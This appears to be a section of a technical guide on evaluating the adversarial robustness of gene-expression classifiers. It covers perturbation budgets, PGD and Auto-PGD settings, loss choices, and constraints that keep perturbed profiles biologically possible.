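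A technical-noise budget for bulk data could therefore range from 0.03 to 0.6, depending on how strongly a gene is expressed. The human column shows real differences between people, but it may still be relevant to a diagnostic classifier, which should give the same answer for two patients with the same disease.

These figures come from bulk sequencing, and single-cell counts are much lower. In a cell with 5,000 counts, a gene with an expected count of 1 would have a standard deviation of about 0.71 on the natural-log scale from sampling alone. If the gene's σ across the dataset is 0.7, sampling noise accounts for essentially all of its variation. A budget of 1 is not absurd for that gene alone, but random noise would not align with the gradient across all the genes.

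Replicates from one laboratory may also understate measurement noise. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world multi-center RNA-seq benchmarking study*, sent identical RNA samples to 45 laboratories, which produced 1,080 sequencing libraries. Some of the samples came from cell lines of two parents and their twin daughters, whose expression differs only slightly. Variation between laboratories exceeded those differences, even when the laboratories measured expression relative to another sample. *Quartet RNA reference materials improve the quality of transcriptomic data* (Yu, Hou and colleagues, 2023), from the project that supplied the family's samples, defines a signal-to-noise ratio that compares differences between samples with differences between technical replicates. A value near zero means that the noise is as large as the signal. Across the 45 laboratories, the ratio for the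 family's samples averaged 19.8 but ranged from 0.3 to 37.6. A classifier that will receive profiles from many hospitals needs a budget based on variation between hospitals, which a single laboratory's replicates don't measure.

An ℓ∞ box is also a poor fit for noise. Suppose the noise is independent between genes and normally distributed with standard deviation s. A budget of ε = s would exclude almost every replicate, since about a third of the genes deviate by more than s. For the box to contain 95% of replicates of a 1,200-gene profile, ε has to be about 4.1s. The attacker can then move every gene by 4.1s at once, which makes the perturbation about four times as large as typical noise in ℓ2 norm. Tests of resistance to noise of a realistic total size should therefore add an ℓ2 limit.

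### Known fold changes

Biologists often disregard changes in expression smaller than twofold. Yu and colleagues, for example, counted a gene as differentially expressed only if its expression at least doubled or halved and the difference was statistically significant. A twofold change corresponds to a budget of ln 2 / σ, or 1.39 for a gene with σ = 0.5. Such a threshold is an attractive basis for the budget because anyone can look it up or compute it without running the classifier.

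Biologists designed the twofold threshold for single genes. If all 1,200 genes change 1.9-fold, none passes it, but the profile has moved about nine-tenths of the distance between two random cells. Even for single genes, the *edgeR User's Guide* describes the usual combination of fold-change and significance cut-offs as ad hoc, because it favours weakly expressed, highly variable genes.

Fold changes between classes give a firmer limit. Suppose no gene differs by more than fourfold between a particular T cell and a particular B cell. Changing each gene by up to twofold can then turn both cells' profiles into the same midpoint profile, to which a classifier can give only one label. No classifier can be robust for both cells at that budget, so a failure there is not evidence of a poor network.

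### Distance to the nearest profile of another class

The same reasoning applies to real data. For each test profile, the analyst finds the nearest profile with a different label and records the Euclidean distance r. If

ε√d < r/2

then every altered profile in the box remains closer to its starting point than to any profile of another class. For two random cells, r is √(2d), so ε has to stay below 0.71. The nearest profile of another class will usually be closer than a random one, which makes the limit stricter still. On this test, the budgets of 1 to 1.2 used by Sadria and colleagues are too large for a typical cell.

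Measuring r in the ℓ∞ norm would be far more permissive. The ℓ∞ distance between two cells is their largest difference in any one gene. With 1,200 independent, normally distributed genes, this distance is typically almost 5 standard deviations, and half of it is about 2.4. The classifier's box may well use the ℓ∞ norm, but the check on whether a label still holds should consider all the genes together.

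The nearest profile gets closer as the dataset grows, and one mislabelled cell can shrink r to almost nothing. A low percentile of the distances, such as the fifth, is safer than the minimum. If closely related subtypes allow only a tiny budget, the analyst could merge them or report them separately.

### Separate budgets for each gene

Standardisation gives each gene its own budget in log units, ε·σ. The budget is largest for the genes that vary most, which often include the markers that distinguish the classes. Suppose a marker has σ = 1 and replicate noise of 0.1, while a stably expressed gene has σ = 0.12 and the same noise. With ε = 0.5, the attack can move the marker by five times its noise but the stable gene by only 0.6 times its noise. Setting each gene's limit at a fixed multiple of its own noise would better imitate measurement error.

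Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, write such limits in a general form:

‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε

If Ω is a diagonal matrix, gene i has its own radius, ε/Ωᵢᵢ. PGD needs little modification to use these radii. In the ℓ∞ case, it clips each gene's perturbation to that gene's radius, and it can scale the step in the same way, as Ben-Tov and colleagues do. The attack cannot change a gene whose radius is zero.

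The weights should suit the purpose of the test. One of Erdemir and colleagues' schemes gives a larger radius to features that correlate more strongly with the label, which makes sense for training a network to withstand attacks on those features. In a test of an expression classifier, the same scheme would allow the largest changes in the genes most likely to indicate the true diagnosis, so a changed prediction might well be correct.

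If Ω is not diagonal, the budget can also respect correlations between genes. Erdemir and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance

√(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. Take two standardised genes with a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 1 gives a distance of 1.03, whereas raising one and lowering the other gives 4.47. The attack can therefore move co-expressed genes together cheaply but pays heavily for separating them. This is probably closer to biological plausibility than any budget that treats genes separately.

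Σ is difficult to estimate because the TCGA table has far more genes than samples, so its sample covariance matrix has no inverse. An analyst would have to regularise the matrix or work with fewer components, and the budget would depend partly on that choice. Erdemir and colleagues found that, on malware, credit-risk and spam data, networks trained with non-uniform perturbations resisted realistic attacks better than networks trained with uniform perturbations of about the same average length. Whether this holds for expression data is an open question.

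### Budgets in other norms

An ℓ2 budget can be compared directly with distances between cells. For 1,200 genes, a tenth of the distance between two random cells is 4.9. A perturbation of this size spread evenly changes each gene by 0.14 standard deviations. But the attack can also apply all 4.9 to a single gene, which for σ = 0.5 is an almost twelvefold change.

An ℓ1 budget has the same loophole. On standardised data, it equals what He and colleagues call sensitivity, the sum of the features' changes, each divided by that feature's standard deviation. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) tests one way to close the loophole. It keeps the ℓ1 budget fixed, gradually tightens a cap on the change to any one feature, and records how much of the original attack's success remains. The same experiment on expression data would show whether a classifier's errors depend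 on implausible jumps in a few genes.

Yu and colleagues offer a possible reference point for an ℓ0 budget. They compared groups of three samples in four classification problems, ranging from breast-cancer subtypes to normal tissues, and found averages of 884 to 4,980 differentially expressed genes. An attack that changes 20 genes therefore affects far fewer genes than usually differ between such classes. However, a large change in one decisive marker could alter the true label, so an ℓ0 budget also needs a limit on each gene's change.

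Ben-Tov and colleagues combine the two in an attack that works within a per-feature limit, then repeatedly freezes the least useful feature and tries again. This cut the number of altered features by up to half. Successful attacks that also obeyed rules learned from the data changed 15 to 30% of features on average. Their tables had only 10 to 13 features, so these percentages should not be applied to expression data. In a table of 16,335 genes, 15% would be about 2,450 genes.

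### Why falling accuracy cannot set the budget

Sadria and colleagues describe a good perturbation budget ε as one that noticeably reduces the classifier's accuracy without substantially disturbing the structure of the data. They checked the structure by eye on UMAP plots, which draw high-dimensional data as a two-dimensional map, and rejected a budget of 3.2 because the map lost its overall shape.

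If ε is chosen because it lowers accuracy to a certain level, the drop in accuracy cannot also be used to measure vulnerability. If one classifier's accuracy falls to 30% at ε = 0.1 and another's only at ε = 1, tuning the budget separately for each would give the same result, that PGD cut accuracy to 30%, even though the second classifier tolerated ten times as much change.

The requirement to preserve structure sets an upper limit on the budget that is independent of the accuracy figures. This limit is only partly helpful, because a map of the whole dataset can keep its shape while individual cells move far, for instance if all the cells of one type shift together. The distance calculation above suggests that this may have happened at ε = 1.2.

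Sadria and colleagues wanted a budget for adversarial training, and for that purpose an analyst may tune ε by trial and error, like any other training setting. If the perturbations are too small to cause errors, the network learns little from them, and if they are so large that the labels no longer hold, it learns the wrong thing. Comparing the network before and after such training at the same ε is also legitimate, because the choice of budget does not guarantee that training will help. However, this does not justify using the original network's accuracy at that ε as a measure of how fragile expression classifiers are.

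An analyst can also legitimately use the point at which accuracy falls, by choosing a target accuracy in advance, such as half the original, and reporting the ε at which the attack reaches it. The budget is then the result, and the analyst still has to compare it with replicate noise or the distance to another class before calling it small.

### Reporting a range

No single anchor settles the budget, and the anchors can differ by a factor of ten or more, so careful studies report results at several values of ε. Readers can then apply their own standard. A laboratory with excellent replicates can look at the small budgets, and a hospital network that pools data from many sites can look at larger ones. For a 1,200-gene table with σ near 0.5, a reasonable set would be 0.03, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 1.4. The smallest value matches technical noise in strongly expressed genes, and 0.2 matches it in genes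 with about 100 counts. At 0.7, the perturbation reaches half the distance between two random cells. At 1.4, it spans the full distance and each gene's expression can double, so errors at that budget are of little use for judging the classifier.

Testing a range of budgets also helps check the attack. A larger box contains every perturbation in a smaller one, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with ε. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), which tested networks on several kinds of tabular data, found that raising the maximum perturbation lowered robust accuracy in 16 of 20 cases. If measured accuracy stays level, the attack may already have found every error it can. A rise means the attack has missed adversarial examples it found with a smaller budget, and the analyst should fix the search before interpreting the results.

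## Choosing step size, iterations, restarts and loss

Measured robust accuracy depends on the perturbation budget and on how well PGD searches within it. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* describes robustness results as particularly sensitive to the attack's configuration.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces the paths PGD takes through image space. Four settings control PGD's search: the step size α, the number of iterations N (T in the pseudocode above), the number of restarts and the loss. If they are poorly chosen, PGD misses adversarial examples and the classifier looks safer than it is.

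### How α, N and ε depend on one another

A gene that moves by α in the same direction in every iteration has moved by Nα after N iterations. Starting from the original profile, PGD can therefore reach the edge of the budget only if

Nα ≥ ε

A random start may put a gene at the wrong edge of the box, and crossing to the other edge requires Nα ≥ 2ε. Both figures are minimums, because the attack also needs extra iterations to change direction.

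The two-gene classifier from the section on how PGD works, again with ε = 1 and a start at the original profile, shows what the step size does:

| Step size α | First error | Lowest margin reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Iteration 61 | −0.4 |
| 0.25 | Iteration 4 | −0.3 |
| 1 | Never | 0.4 |

With α = 0.01, the attack stops too early if N is small. After 40 iterations, the margin is still 0.2 and the classifier is still correct. With 100 iterations, the attack finds the worst point in the box, because its steps are short enough to land inside the narrow strip that steps of 0.25 skip over. With α = 1, x₁ alternates between −1 and 0, and the margin between 0.7 and 0.4, for as long as the attack runs.

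Mądry and colleagues used quite different ratios for their two image datasets:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget ε | 0.3 | 8 |
| Step size α | 0.01 (ε/30) | 2 (ε/4) |
| Iterations N in training | 40 | 7 |
| Nα in training | 1.3ε | 1.75ε |
| Most iterations in cross-entropy tests | 100 | 20 |
| Nα in the longest of these tests | 3.3ε | 5ε |

The training runs began at random points, so some pixels could not cross the box before the run ended. On MNIST, a pixel that starts at −0.3 and always moves up reaches only 0.1 in 40 iterations. This is tolerable in training because each image is attacked many times from new starting points. For testing, the longer runs are the better example to follow. On CIFAR-10, increasing the iterations from 7 to 20 lowered the trained network's accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%, and other changes to the settings made no significant difference.

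A study that tests several budgets should scale the step size α with ε. A fixed α of 0.05 is larger than the whole budget at ε = 0.03, while at ε = 1.4 it needs at least 28 iterations to reach the edge. According to the documentation page *Gradient-based attacks*, an older version of the attack library Foolbox had an option that did this scaling automatically, searching over ε and α together and keeping their ratio constant.

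### When ε also stands for the step size

Two papers on expression data do not clearly distinguish α from ε. In the PGD formula that Fievet and colleagues give in their introduction, ε is both the step size and the limit in the projection. If the formula were followed literally from the original profile, the first iteration would be identical to FGSM. After that, the change to each gene could only be −ε, 0 or +ε, as in the last row of the two-gene table. The attack could still beat FGSM, but it could not make adjustments smaller than ε. The paper gives this formula as background, and its own attacks work differently.

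Sadria and colleagues include α in their formula, but in the text they call ε the step size and say that a "predefined perturbation range" limits the result. Taken literally, this would mean that ε = 1.2 is not the budget, and ten steps of 1.2 could move a gene by 12 standard deviations if the range were wide enough. Their FGSM results don't have this ambiguity, because FGSM takes a single step of size ε. For PGD, they give no value for α, N or the number of restarts in the main text, so anyone repeating the experiment has to look in the published code.

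### Random starts and restarts

A restart repeats the whole run from a new random point in the box. The profile counts as robust only if every run fails.

In the two-gene example, PGD with α = 0.25 never finds the worst margin from the original profile. A random start shifts the values that x₁ can land on, and one start in five lets it land inside the strip. If a single run succeeds with probability q, then R independent runs succeed at least once with probability

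1 − (1 − q)ᴿ

If each run independently succeeds with probability q = 0.2, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67% with five runs and 99% with twenty. For q = 0.01, these chances fall to 5% and 18%. Restarts therefore help most with profiles on which PGD fails because of an unlucky starting point, and they do little when nearly every start gets stuck at the same point.

Each iteration needs one gradient, so R runs of N iterations need N × R gradients per profile. For example, five runs of 100 iterations need 500. Restarting only on the profiles for which no earlier run has succeeded avoids much of this computation.

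Longer runs can strengthen an attack with less computation than restarts. With 40 iterations and one start, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy under attack on their MNIST network. Using 20 starts lowered this to 90.4% but required 800 gradients per image, while one run of 100 iterations lowered it to 91.8% with an eighth as many gradients. Combining 20 starts with 100 iterations lowered it to 89.3%. The extra iterations probably helped more than usual because the step size on MNIST was small.

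Restarts may affect measured accuracy more than they affect which classifier appears more robust. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reran PGD from three random starting points per image. The attack success rate rose on all four image datasets, but the network with differential attention remained more vulnerable than the standard one at small budgets.

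### Auto-PGD

The best fixed step size differs between classifiers, and an analyst can't know it in advance. Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to adjust the step during the run. It starts with α = 2ε, large enough to move any gene's value from one edge of the box to the other, and shortens the step when progress slows.

Each iteration first computes an ordinary PGD step and then mixes in some of the previous move, a technique called momentum:

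z = Π[ δ⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(g) ]

δ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[ δ⁽ᵗ⁾ + 0.75 · (z − δ⁽ᵗ⁾) + 0.25 · (δ⁽ᵗ⁾ − δ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾) ]

As before, g is the gradient and Π the projection. The very first step has no momentum.

At fixed checkpoints, the algorithm decides whether to halve α. For N = 100, the formula for the checkpoints puts them at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

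- Fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size α, Auto-PGD resumes from the perturbation with the highest loss so far. Even if it halves α at every opportunity, α stays at ε or more for the first 41 iterations and is ε/64 for the last few. Auto-PGD therefore explores the box early in the run and later refines the best point it has found.

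On the two-gene classifier, plain PGD with α = 2ε never succeeds, because x₁ keeps jumping between −1 and 1. Momentum breaks this cycle, and Auto-PGD's third step reaches (−0.375, −1), where the margin is −0.35. Getting so close to the worst point this early is partly luck, which the smaller steps later in the run don't depend on.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with fixed-step PGD on 43 image networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Each attack ran for 100 iterations with five restarts. The fixed-step versions used a step size α of ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε, each with and without momentum. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the 43 networks.

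On average, Auto-PGD did only slightly better than the fixed-step version that most often did best, α = ε/4 with momentum, reducing robust accuracy to 54.00% compared with 54.84%. Replacing cross-entropy with either of two other losses lowered both averages by about four points or more, so the loss mattered more than the step schedule on these networks. Auto-PGD lost mainly on networks where the extreme step of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that those networks have misleading gradients, so that PGD with huge steps works as a kind of informed random search.

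### When cross-entropy gradients vanish

Written in terms of the logits' gradients, the cross-entropy gradient from the first section becomes

∇L = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, summed over the wrong classes i

where p_y is the probability of the true class and z_y its logit. If the network is almost certain of the right answer, p_y is close to 1, every other p_i is close to 0, and the whole gradient shrinks towards zero.

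PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient does no harm unless rounding removes part or all of it. Networks usually run in single precision, which stores about seven significant digits. Once the true class's logit leads the others by more than about 17, p_y rounds to exactly 1 and the first term disappears. The attack can still raise the wrong classes' logits, but the gradient no longer shows how to lower the true one. At a lead of roughly 90 to 100, the other probabilities also round to zero. The whole gradient is then zero, and so is its sign, so no gene moves and the profile appears perfectly robust.

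A tumour-or-normal network with a single output can have this problem for only one class. It usually turns its output s into a tumour probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and the gradient contains the factor p − t, where t is 1 for tumour and 0 for normal. At s = 20, p rounds to 1 in single precision, so the factor for a tumour sample is exactly zero. At s = −20, p is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which single precision can store, so PGD still works on a normal sample. Tumour profiles would then wrongly appear more robust than normal ones.

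Expression classifiers with near-perfect accuracy may be prone to this. When a network classifies every training profile correctly, doubling all its logits lowers the training loss, so continued training tends to inflate them. Perfect separation is easy when genes outnumber samples, as in the TCGA table. Early stopping and penalties on large weights both limit this growth, so a highly accurate classifier may still have small logits. The analyst can check by listing how far the true class's logit exceeds the next largest for each test profile.

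Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network by dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, which doesn't change the predicted class, and then running 100 iterations of PGD. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. In their main tests, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left this network at 79.67% accuracy, barely below its 81.30% on unaltered images. With a different loss and several target classes, accuracy fell to 41.16%.

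Dividing the logits by a constant also works on an expression classifier. Logits of 40, 10 and 0 give the top class a probability that rounds to 1, but dividing them by 10 lowers it to 0.94. A much larger divisor than necessary makes all the classes almost equally probable, so the attack no longer concentrates on the closest competing class.

Training the network to be less confident is a risky way around the problem. Label smoothing does this by giving the wrong classes a small share of the target probability. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) combined heavy label smoothing with training on one-step adversarial examples. As they increased the smoothing, accuracy against 20 iterations of PGD rose from 0% to about 75%, which they attribute to gradients that misled the attack. The effect was much weaker when training used ten attack iterations.

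### Losses built from logits

Another solution is to leave probabilities out of the loss. The CW loss, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, is the logit margin between the strongest wrong class and the true class:

CW = max z_i − z_y, with the maximum over the wrong classes i

The Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss is the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, z_i − z_y. It is negative while the classifier is right and positive once the classifier is wrong. Its gradient, ∇z_i − ∇z_y, has no factor that shrinks as confidence grows, whereas the cross-entropy gradient does. With two classes, the two losses produce the same sign steps until the cross-entropy gradient becomes small enough for rounding to change it, so CW avoids this risk without any drawback.

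CW is not always stronger than cross-entropy when there are more classes. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, 40 iterations left 94.0% accuracy with CW and 93.2% with cross-entropy. CW was stronger on average across Croce and Hein's 43 networks, where Auto-PGD left an average accuracy of 49.46% with CW and 54.00% with cross-entropy.

CW still depends on the scale of the logits, and extreme scaling could in principle cause rounding problems again. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

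DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 40, 10 and 0 with the first class true, DLR is −30/40 = −0.75. Dividing the logits by 10 gives −3/4, the same value. Auto-PGD's average fell to 48.53% with this loss. On individual networks, CW was at worst 21 percentage points less effective than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

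DLR needs at least three classes, and its targeted version needs four because it also uses the fourth-largest logit, so neither fits a tumour-or-normal classifier. Replacing the missing third-largest logit with the second-largest makes the numerator and denominator cancel, which leaves a loss of −1 and zero gradient for every correctly classified profile. For two classes, CW is the natural choice. If the network has a single output s, the attack lowers s for tumour samples and raises it for normal ones.

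### AutoAttack and recent practice

Croce and Hein named their combination of four attacks AutoAttack. It counts a success if any of the four causes an error:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class.
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that alters square patches of an image.

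AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 networks from published defences, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. On one network, accuracy was 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss and 0% under Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss.

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 still use these tools, often with less computation. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes Auto-PGD with the 2020 settings, including the first step of 2ε. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack on 1,024 images per network. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, tested a quarter of the images and cut the iterations from 100 to 40, on the grounds that vulnerable images usually fail early. Fixed-step PGD is also still used as an extra check. *MemLoss* (2025)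 ran it with ε = 8/255, α = 0.01 (about ε/3), 40 iterations and five restarts, and found that more iterations or restarts lowered robust accuracy only slightly.

In *Less is more*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) measured what each part of AutoAttack contributes, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On one adversarially trained network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy had a success rate of 28.6% and needed about 196 forward and backward passes per image. Adding the targeted version raised the success rate to 32.2% and the total to 1,440 passes. Adding FAB and Square Attack brought the total to 6,683 passes without raising the success rate further. Random starts typically changed the result by 0.1 percentage points or less. On a network with misleading gradients, though, Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%.

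These findings apply fairly well to expression data. The two Auto-PGD attacks transfer directly to a list of genes, but Square Attack does not, because neighbouring columns in an expression table are not related in the way neighbouring pixels are. A black-box check therefore needs a different search.

The targeted runs are slow, and a faster substitute may be nearly as effective. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, used cross-entropy for the initial gradient and untargeted DLR for the rest of the run. On one CIFAR-10 network, this reduced accuracy to 67.67% in 276 seconds, while the targeted attack reduced it to 67.29% in 1,938 seconds. Using the two losses in the opposite order was less effective, leaving 69.55% accuracy.

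### A starting configuration for 2,500 genes

No published comparison has settled the best settings for expression classifiers, so the following values extrapolate from images:

| Setting | Starting value |
|---|---|
| Main attack | Auto-PGD, first step 2ε |
| Iterations | 100 |
| Starts | 5: the original profile and 4 random points |
| Loss with two classes | CW |
| Loss with three or more classes | Cross-entropy and DLR, in separate runs |
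| Second attack | Fixed-step PGD, α = ε/4, 40 iterations, CW |

The rules for α and N do not depend on the number of genes, because every gene moves in every iteration. For the budgets suggested earlier (0.03, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 1.4), the fixed step sizes are 0.0075, 0.025, 0.05, 0.175 and 0.35. Forty such steps cover ten times the budget, which is more than enough to cross the box and reverse direction. Extra constraints on which profiles are possible can require a different step schedule.

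The analyst has little reason to limit computation as the image studies do. A network with 2,500 inputs and hidden layers of 128 and 64 units has about 330,000 weights. Two sets of five 100-iteration runs take 1,000 gradients per profile, or roughly 660 million multiplications. A modern graphics processor can finish that for 10,000 profiles in minutes. With four or more classes, the analyst can also run targeted DLR attacks against the most probable wrong classes for every profile that is still classified correctly.

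Software defaults need checking before the first run. Torchattacks, a Python attack library, runs Auto-PGD with only 10 iterations, one start and the cross-entropy loss by default. It also requires inputs between 0 and 1, whereas standardised profiles contain many negative values. One solution is to map all genes into that range with the same linear formula, scale ε by the same factor, and undo the mapping inside the classifier. The network must also be in evaluation mode. Fievet and colleagues' network, for instance, has dropout layers that randomly switch off half the hidden units during training, and leaving them on would make the gradient change between calls.

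To check whether the settings are strong enough, the analyst can take a few hundred profiles that were still classified correctly after the attack and attack them again with 400 iterations and 20 starts. If the classifier now mislabels more than a handful, the whole test set needs the stronger settings, and other tests for a failed attack are worth running.

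## Keeping altered profiles biologically possible

A perturbation can stay within the budget and still produce a profile that no sequencer could. Real expression values come from whole, non-negative counts that share a total, and many genes rise and fall together. PGD as described so far enforces none of these constraints. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) ran plain PGD against a network that detects traffic from hijacked computers (botnets). The attack fooled the network on all 389 test records, but none of the altered records met the constraints of real network traffic. An attack on an expression classifier could have the same problem, and the resulting errors would then be poor evidence of how the classifier performs on real samples.

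### Counts below zero

A gene with a count of zero still has the value zero after the log transform. If gene j has mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ, its lowest possible standardised input is

−μⱼ / σⱼ

Suppose a gene has μ = 0.4 and σ = 0.8. In a cell that does not express the gene, its standardised value is −0.5. With ε = 1, plain PGD can move this value anywhere from −1.5 to 0.5, and −1.5 corresponds to −0.55 normalised counts. The floor restricts the attack to values from −0.5 to 0.5.

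The repair is a small change to the projection. PGD clips each gene between these two limits:

lower limit = max(xⱼ − ε, −μⱼ/σⱼ)

upper limit = xⱼ + ε

The allowed set is still a box, so clipping returns the nearest allowed point. A random starting point must come from the same reduced range. Under an ℓ2 budget, PGD can shrink the perturbation first and then clip it at the lower limit. Clipping never lengthens the perturbation, so the result satisfies both constraints, although it may not be the nearest point that does.

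The floor at zero weakens the attack most on single-cell data. In a cell where 90% of 2,500 genes are at zero, the attack can only raise those 2,250 genes. If half of them would have to be lowered to do damage, the attack cannot use those 1,125 genes. For a linear score with weights of equal size, the maximum damage falls to 55% of that possible with plain PGD. By the same reasoning, bulk profiles, with 10 to 40% zeros, would lose only 5 to 20%.

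### Fractional counts

In the worked case, the highest allowed input of 0.5 corresponds to 1.23 normalised counts. If the cell has 5,000 counts and preprocessing rescales them to 10,000, one molecule equals 2 normalised counts, so 1.23 is about 0.6 of a molecule. Zero is the only whole number of molecules in the allowed range, so the gene's actual count cannot change at ε = 1. Adding one molecule would raise the input to 0.87, which requires ε = 1.37.

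To repair this, the analyst converts the altered profile back to counts, rounds them, repeats the preprocessing and runs the classifier again. Rounding each count towards its original value always keeps the gene within its limit. For example, with σ = 0.7 and ε = 0.2, PGD may raise a count of 3 to 3.53. This should be rounded down to 3, because the nearest whole number, 4, is 0.36 standard deviations from the original count and exceeds ε.

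At small perturbation budgets, rounding the altered values to whole counts will return most genes in a single-cell profile to their original counts, and the attack may then fail. Rounding affects bulk data much less, because one count more or less is a small change for a gene with 1,000.

The retest is therefore essential. Simonetto and colleagues tried a similar repair, using a mathematical solver to look for a record near each of PGD's finished examples that obeyed all the rules. On the botnet table, the solver made every record valid, but the network then classified them all correctly. On a table of loans, it found a valid record in only 2.4% of cases, and none of those fooled the network. If rounding also undoes the attack on an expression profile, the analyst needs a search that uses whole-number molecule counts from the start.

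### Fixed totals and undetected genes

After depth normalisation, the counts of all the measured genes add up to a fixed total, such as 10,000. PGD can change this total by raising expression more than it lowers it. Multiplying every normalised count by 10,000 and dividing by the new sum restores the total, but also shifts genes that PGD left alone. If the altered counts add up to 11,000, an unaltered count of 6 falls to 5.45. On the log(1 + x) scale, this is a shift of 0.12 standard deviations for a gene with σ = 0.7. Rescaling can undo part of the attack or push a gene over a small perturbation budget, so the classifier's output and the budget both need to be checked again. If the classifier uses only 2,500 of the measured genes, their sum can vary as long as it stays below 10,000.

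Rescaling leaves zeros at zero, but PGD makes many of them positive. In the cell with 2,250 undetected genes, raising half of them slightly would reduce the share of zeros from 90% to 45%. The resulting profile would be strange even if each value were possible on its own.

One way to keep altered profiles biologically possible is to bar the attack from changing any gene whose measured expression is zero. This is probably too strict, because a zero may mean only that the sequencer missed the gene. A better rule might let the attack raise a limited number of these genes above zero, chosen from those that other cells of the same type express.

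### Genes that may not change, and genes that change together

A mask is a list with a 1 for every gene the attack may change and a 0 for every gene it may not. PGD multiplies each step by the mask, and a random start by the same mask:

δ ← Π[ δ + α · mask · sign(g) ]

The obvious genes to freeze are those that define the label. If a laboratory identifies B cells by the gene CD19, a profile with altered CD19 may no longer belong to a B cell. Some tables also include the patient's age or sex, and those columns need a mask too. Without a mask, an attack will change whatever the model is sensitive to. He and colleagues ran DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, on a census table, and it changed the recorded race in 648 of 6,513 records.

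Masks also limit what an attack tests. A classifier that withstands an attack with its marker genes frozen may still fail when measurement error affects those genes, so it makes sense to run the attack with and without the mask.

Correlations are harder to repair. Two genes under the same control normally rise and fall together, but PGD will raise one and lower the other if the gradient points that way. Such changes use up more of the Mahalanobis budget described earlier, which discourages them. Another option is to let the attack change only the strengths of a few dozen principal components, each of which moves many genes in a pattern found in the data. This prevents most unnatural combinations, but also any real variation that the components don't capture.

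### Attacking the raw counts

PGD can avoid some of these repairs by changing the counts themselves. The analyst makes the preprocessing a fixed first layer of the network, using the gene list, means and standard deviations from training, and computes gradients through that layer.

Let cᵢ be the count of gene i, T the cell's total and K the target total, so that uᵢ = K·cᵢ/T is the normalised count. If gᵢ is the gradient at the network's input, the chain rule gives

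∂L/∂cⱼ = (K/T) · (hⱼ − Σᵢ hᵢcᵢ/T)

with hᵢ = gᵢ / (σᵢ(1 + uᵢ))

The term hⱼ is the direct effect of gene j. The sum, which is the same for all j, is the effect of raising the cell's total, which dilutes every gene. Every altered profile automatically has the right total, but PGD must still keep counts from going below zero and round them to whole numbers. It also needs a separate limit and step size for each gene, because one extra molecule is a much larger relative change for a rare gene than for an abundant one.

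This version exposes a weakness that an attack on standardised values cannot. T includes genes that the classifier doesn't use, so changing their counts also changes the classifier's inputs. Adding 500 counts to those genes in a 5,000-count cell lowers every other normalised value by 9%. Whether to mask the unused genes depends on what the test is for. Contaminating RNA could plausibly cause this kind of shift, so a test of technical error should probably leave them unmasked.

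### Constrained PGD

Constrained PGD (C-PGD), which Simonetto and colleagues introduced, builds the rules into the loss. Each rule becomes a penalty that is zero when the profile obeys it and grows with the size of the violation. The last column shows how the method would apply to expression data:

| Rule | Penalty | Expression example |
|---|---|---|
| a is at most b | max(0, a − b) | No count is below zero |
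| a equals b | Absolute value of a − b | Normalised counts add up to 10,000 |
| a is one of several values | Distance to the nearest of them | Counts are whole numbers |
| Both of two rules hold | Sum of the two penalties | No negative counts and a fixed total |
| At least one of two rules holds | Smaller of the two penalties | A gene is at zero or has at least one count |

The attack then maximises the cross-entropy loss minus the sum of the penalties. Its update is

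x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[ R( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇L − Σ∇P) ) ]

where the sum runs over the gradients of the penalties P. R is a repair function for rules whose penalties are not convex, such as the whole-number rule. C-PGD leaves those penalties out of the gradient and changes the values directly.

This formula doesn't weight the penalties, which could cause trouble with sign steps. Suppose an attack on normalised counts has pushed the total slightly too high. The penalty for the total then has a slope of 1 for every gene. If the slopes of the loss are around 0.05, the penalty determines every sign, and the step lowers all the genes together, whether or not that helps the attack. An analyst who adapts C-PGD to expression data would do well to weight the penalties and check how often they outweigh the loss.

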